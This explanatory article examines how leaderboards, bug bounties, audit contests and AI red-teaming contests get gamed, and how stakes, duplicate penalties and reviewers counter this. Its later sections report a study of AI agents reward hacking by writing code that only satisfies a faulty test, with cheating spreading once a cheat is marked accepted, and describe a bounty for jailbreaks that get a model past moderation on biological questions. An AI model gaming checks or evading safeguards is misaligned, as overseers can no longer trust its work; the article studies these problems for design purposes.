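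Private testing was a form of optimisation that Arena permitted. Arena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that everyone may test several versions. This suggests that the old policy had left the point unclear, and small laboratories may have missed the option because they didn't know about it.

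Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. If the old votes stay in the total, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point error to about 7 points. Both sides had interests to protect, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena depends on the reputation of its ranking.

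### Dishonest votes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied dishonest votes, whereas the Arena dispute concerned honest ones. It used a simulated copy of the site to avoid affecting the real ranking. If a voter could tell which model had written an answer, a few hundred to a few thousand votes could move a leading model up or down several places.

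The researchers told Arena's developers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast each user could vote, and a system for spotting malicious users. It began adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. These measures raise the cost of each false vote, as a deposit raises the cost of a false node, but they can't show why a real person prefers an answer. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the live ranking.

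### Numerai's matching stakes

The hedge fund Numerai runs a tournament to evaluate models that predict share prices. Data scientists submit predictions, and Numerai scores them after the market has moved. Nobody can look up the answers beforehand, so this is close to an ideal hidden test, although entrants could still profit from luck.

According to Foresight Institute's *Staking, Signals, and Other Techniques for Intelligence Coordination*, attackers flooded the early tournament with random predictions from thousands of accounts. Like testing 27 versions of a model, this works because some entries will do well by chance. If each account has an even chance of a good month, about five in 5,000 will have ten good months in a row.

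Numerai responded by asking entrants to stake its token, NMR. Accounts with good predictions earn more NMR, and those with bad ones lose part of their stake. Someone who guesses at random now loses money about as often as they make it, and someone with 5,000 accounts has to make a separate deposit for each.

Numerai also paid a bonus for a high place on its leaderboard, with no matching penalty for a low one. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes three accounts that each staked 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. Their scores added up to zero in every round. If one account gained 5%, the other two might lose 2% and 3%. Their owner therefore risked nothing overall at first, while the luckiest account climbed the leaderboard and collected the bonus. Their combined stake grew from 120 to 222 NMR in less than six months.

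Numerai first decided to cancel the payouts and ban the accounts, but then let the owner keep the money and withheld only the bonus for the 100 days before it was due to end. One reason was that the owner was taking a real risk. The owner had never evened out the stakes, and by then the accounts held 167, 38 and 17 NMR, so the payouts no longer added up to zero even when the scores did. Numerai also considered itself responsible for designing rules that entrants couldn't exploit, and didn't want them to worry about which strategies it might punish.

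Payouts now depend on an entrant's score, not rank, according to Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage*. Tactics changed from thousands of free accounts to three matching deposits, which suggests that stakes did discourage random guessing, though two episodes are weak evidence. The second episode also shows that a stake deters a cheater only if they can't hold another stake that gains when the first loses.

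### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

AI red-teaming is too new to have much of a record of cheating. The closest older practices are bug bounties, in which software makers pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, and audit contests, in which many outsiders look for flaws in the same program for a share of a prize.

Curl, a free data-transfer program with about 30 billion installations, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after what its founder called a flood of junk reports (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. In its earlier years, over 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities. That share fell below 5% in 2025, as people submitted long, plausible AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

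Curl paid an average of about $1,150 per vulnerability. At that rate, a report with a 1% chance of success was worth $11.50 to the sender, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. Curl's volunteers and staff might then spend hours establishing that the flaw didn't exist. LWN reports that curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but submitters stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped somewhat.

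A deposit of more than $11.50, refundable for honest reports, would have made such a gamble unprofitable. Stenberg considered charging a fee but decided against it, because collecting small sums from many countries is a lot of work and a fee would put off some people with real findings. He removed the reward instead.

He suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but his own evidence is mixed. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports those projects received had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply, so a bounty alone can't explain the increase.

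Reports dropped substantially in February, when curl also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without a reward. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all were written with AI, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, so curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as before. The effect of removing the reward is hard to isolate. It may have driven away the people sending junk, but AI tools had also improved, and maintainers of projects such as Firefox and the Linux kernel told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend.

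Good reports put even more pressure on reviewers than false ones, because real flaws have to be fixed. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was worried about his colleagues' health. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) later announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. Anyone paying for more red-teaming therefore has to budget for people to read the results, even if nobody cheats.

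### A reviewer who resubmitted other people's reports

Reviewers may cheat too. In 2022 a HackerOne employee copied confidential reports and sent them to the affected customers under a false name to collect a second bounty. According to Franceschi-Bicchierai in Vice, the employee's job was to sort incoming reports, so they had access to everything the scheme needed.

The reported flaws were real, so reproducing them would not have exposed the scheme. Duplicate reports were not suspicious either, since researchers often find the same flaw independently. The Stack reports that the scheme came to light on 22 June, when a customer doubted that one report's match with another was a coincidence. That report had also used threatening language.

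HackerOne then searched its access logs and found that only one employee had opened every report that customers thought somebody had copied, according to Security Affairs' *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties*. The company cut off the employee's access within about a day of the complaint and dismissed the employee a week later. In less than three months of access, the employee had contacted seven customers and collected a handful of bounties.

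HackerOne's customers, like Gridcoin, had paid the wrong person for real work. They rely on its reviewers partly because checking everything twice would defeat the purpose of hiring them. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* says staff can usually trust HackerOne's confirmation that a flaw is real, but should look again if its severity is unclear. This division of labour is sensible because a test can't settle how severe a flaw is, but it wouldn't have caught the employee.

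### Paying less for duplicates

Code4rena, which announced in May 2026 that it was closing, ran audit contests for blockchain software. Entrants, called wardens, searched a client's program for flaws and split a prize pool according to the shares they earned. The company had to plan for wardens reporting one flaw from several accounts, a form of Sybil attack.

Its answer was to reduce the total award as duplicates increased. Under the original rule, a high-risk flaw reported by n accounts earned a total of

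10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

shares, which the accounts divided equally. Someone who alone found a flaw and reported it once received 10 shares. If the same person reported it from two accounts, each received 4.5, for a total of 9. Code4rena later replaced 0.9 with 0.85, which lowered the total for two reports to 8.5, as Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out. (These figures leave out a 30% bonus for the best report on each flaw.) Several reports from one account counted as one, so the reduction applied only across accounts.

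The rule also rewarded originality without anyone having to judge it. In one of Code4rena's examples, a warden who alone found a high-risk flaw received about $4,800. Another high-risk flaw attracted 19 reports, and most wardens who described it properly got $17 each. But the rule also penalised honest people who happened to find the same flaw, because it treated them as one cheat. Under the later rule, two strangers would get 4.25 shares each instead of 5.

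*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) criticizes such formulas. The penalty always costs a sole finder money, but it may not if others have reported the same flaw. The change from 0.9 to 0.85 nearly halved the largest possible gain without removing it. Drastic Watermelon nevertheless considered the contests robust in practice, because entrants can rarely predict how many others will find a flaw, platforms keep records that may later link their accounts, and many researchers value their reputations. The article gives no case of anyone profiting this way.

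Code4rena's formula relied on human judges, who decided whether a flaw was real, how serious it was and which reports were duplicates. They could give a weak duplicate a quarter, half or three-quarters of the usual credit. If a judge treated two descriptions of one flaw as separate findings, the reduction for duplicates didn't apply. The judges were paid from the same prize pool.

For a time, Code4rena also had a simple test for which flaws counted as new. Its *Historical info* describes a race between automated tools in the first hour of each contest. The company gave all wardens the winning tool's report, and nobody could claim a reward for flaws the best tools had already found.

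### How an AI red-teaming contest chose its winners

In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000, split into ten prizes of $50,000, for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Each team could report up to five distinct flaws, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. The contest attracted 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, according to a copy of the contest page (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*).

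OpenAI was looking for failures such as deception, hidden goals and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the task. Infosecurity Magazine lists the judging criteria as severity, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility. Software can test only reproducibility, so OpenAI appointed seven judges. Three were its own staff, and others came from Anthropic, the testing group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

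If every submission had contained five issues, the judges would have had 1,035 to consider. At half an hour per issue, with one judge for each, that is about 74 hours per judge. This workload is manageable for a single contest with large prizes and willing experts, but hard to sustain at the rate curl receives reports.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took a different approach and offered $25,000 for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The prompt had to make the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions from a new chat without triggering its moderation system. Only the first success would win the full prize, so OpenAI didn't have to compare the severity of unrelated flaws or divide an award between duplicates. Somebody still had to judge whether the answers were good enough, however, and OpenAI could give smaller awards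 at its discretion.

OpenAI also admitted only people it had invited or whose applications it had approved. This makes false identities less useful and limits how many people see dangerous material, but an outsider who finds a kind of failure OpenAI hadn't thought to ask about gets no reward.

### AI agents that copy accepted cheats

Participants may increasingly be AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments (with the plans fixed in advance) on how cheating spreads among AI agents. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

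Each agent received a programming task with a mistake in one of its tests, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

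Those figures come from one OpenAI model, and results for other models varied. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results don't show which company's models are safer, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

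Telling agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 out of 68 cheat without a bad example to follow, compared with 4 out of 68 in a team that had an empty record and no such statement. Accepting any work that passes the visible checks is a common rule in paid work, and human participants also learn what a payer really checks, but copies of one model are likely to react in the same way at the same time.

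Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it, since the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated.

Suppose 1,000 agents share a record and 7% cheat at first. A reviewer that catches 99% of cheats has about an even chance of accepting at least one of the 70. If every agent then sees an accepted cheat and reacts like those in Vaid's main experiment, about 940 will cheat next time. A detection rate that is excellent for separate participants may be too low for agents that read each other's work. Vaid suggests using hidden tests before marking anything as accepted.

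Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning the others before a cheat was marked as accepted. When one posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of the others cheated. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

The last result comes closest to testing slashing, but the agents in the study had no money to lose. On a reward network, the stake belongs to the operator, who can switch to a more honest model or keep the agents from seeing each other's work. So whether penalties work depends on how operators respond, which the study didn't examine.

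Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The experiments are still a strong reason not to treat agreement between AI judges, or repeated success by AI workers, as independent evidence if those judges or workers can see which earlier answers were accepted.

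### Which checks suit which claims

A payer can verify some claims automatically for every submission and estimate others from a sample, but it has to rely on people it trusts to judge the rest.

| Check | Evaluation | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap enough for every submission | Answers to hidden questions with one right answer; forecasts once the outcome is known; the calculation of a score from recorded votes | Whether a reliable failure happens again; whether it meets an exact condition set in advance; repeat reports from one account |
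| Sampling | How people's preferences divide; whether voters pay attention; whether the released model behaves like the tested one | How often an irregular failure occurs; how many other prompts cause it; whether reviewers' decisions hold up |
| Trusted reviewers | Whether the test measures what users need; which of two specialist answers is better | Severity; novelty; whether two reports describe the same flaw |

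The table omits the number of private tests behind a score because the effort needed to count them depends on who is counting. Arena can count them from its own records with almost no effort, but Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of contests from the site and infer which unnamed models belonged to which company. A leaderboard could publish the number next to each score.

Once a company can train on hidden test questions, a high score may reflect practice on the test, so the payer has to keep spending money on new ones. Numerai avoids this expense because it scores predictions against new market results, but few of the things people want from a chatbot have an outcome that can be checked this way.

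A payer can also use sampling to check reviewers. The calculation is the same as for hidden test tasks, so rechecking about 30 random decisions will probably expose a reviewer who gets one in ten wrong. The sample has to include rejections, because a payer that rechecks only the reports it is about to pay for will never find good reports that a careless reviewer rejected.
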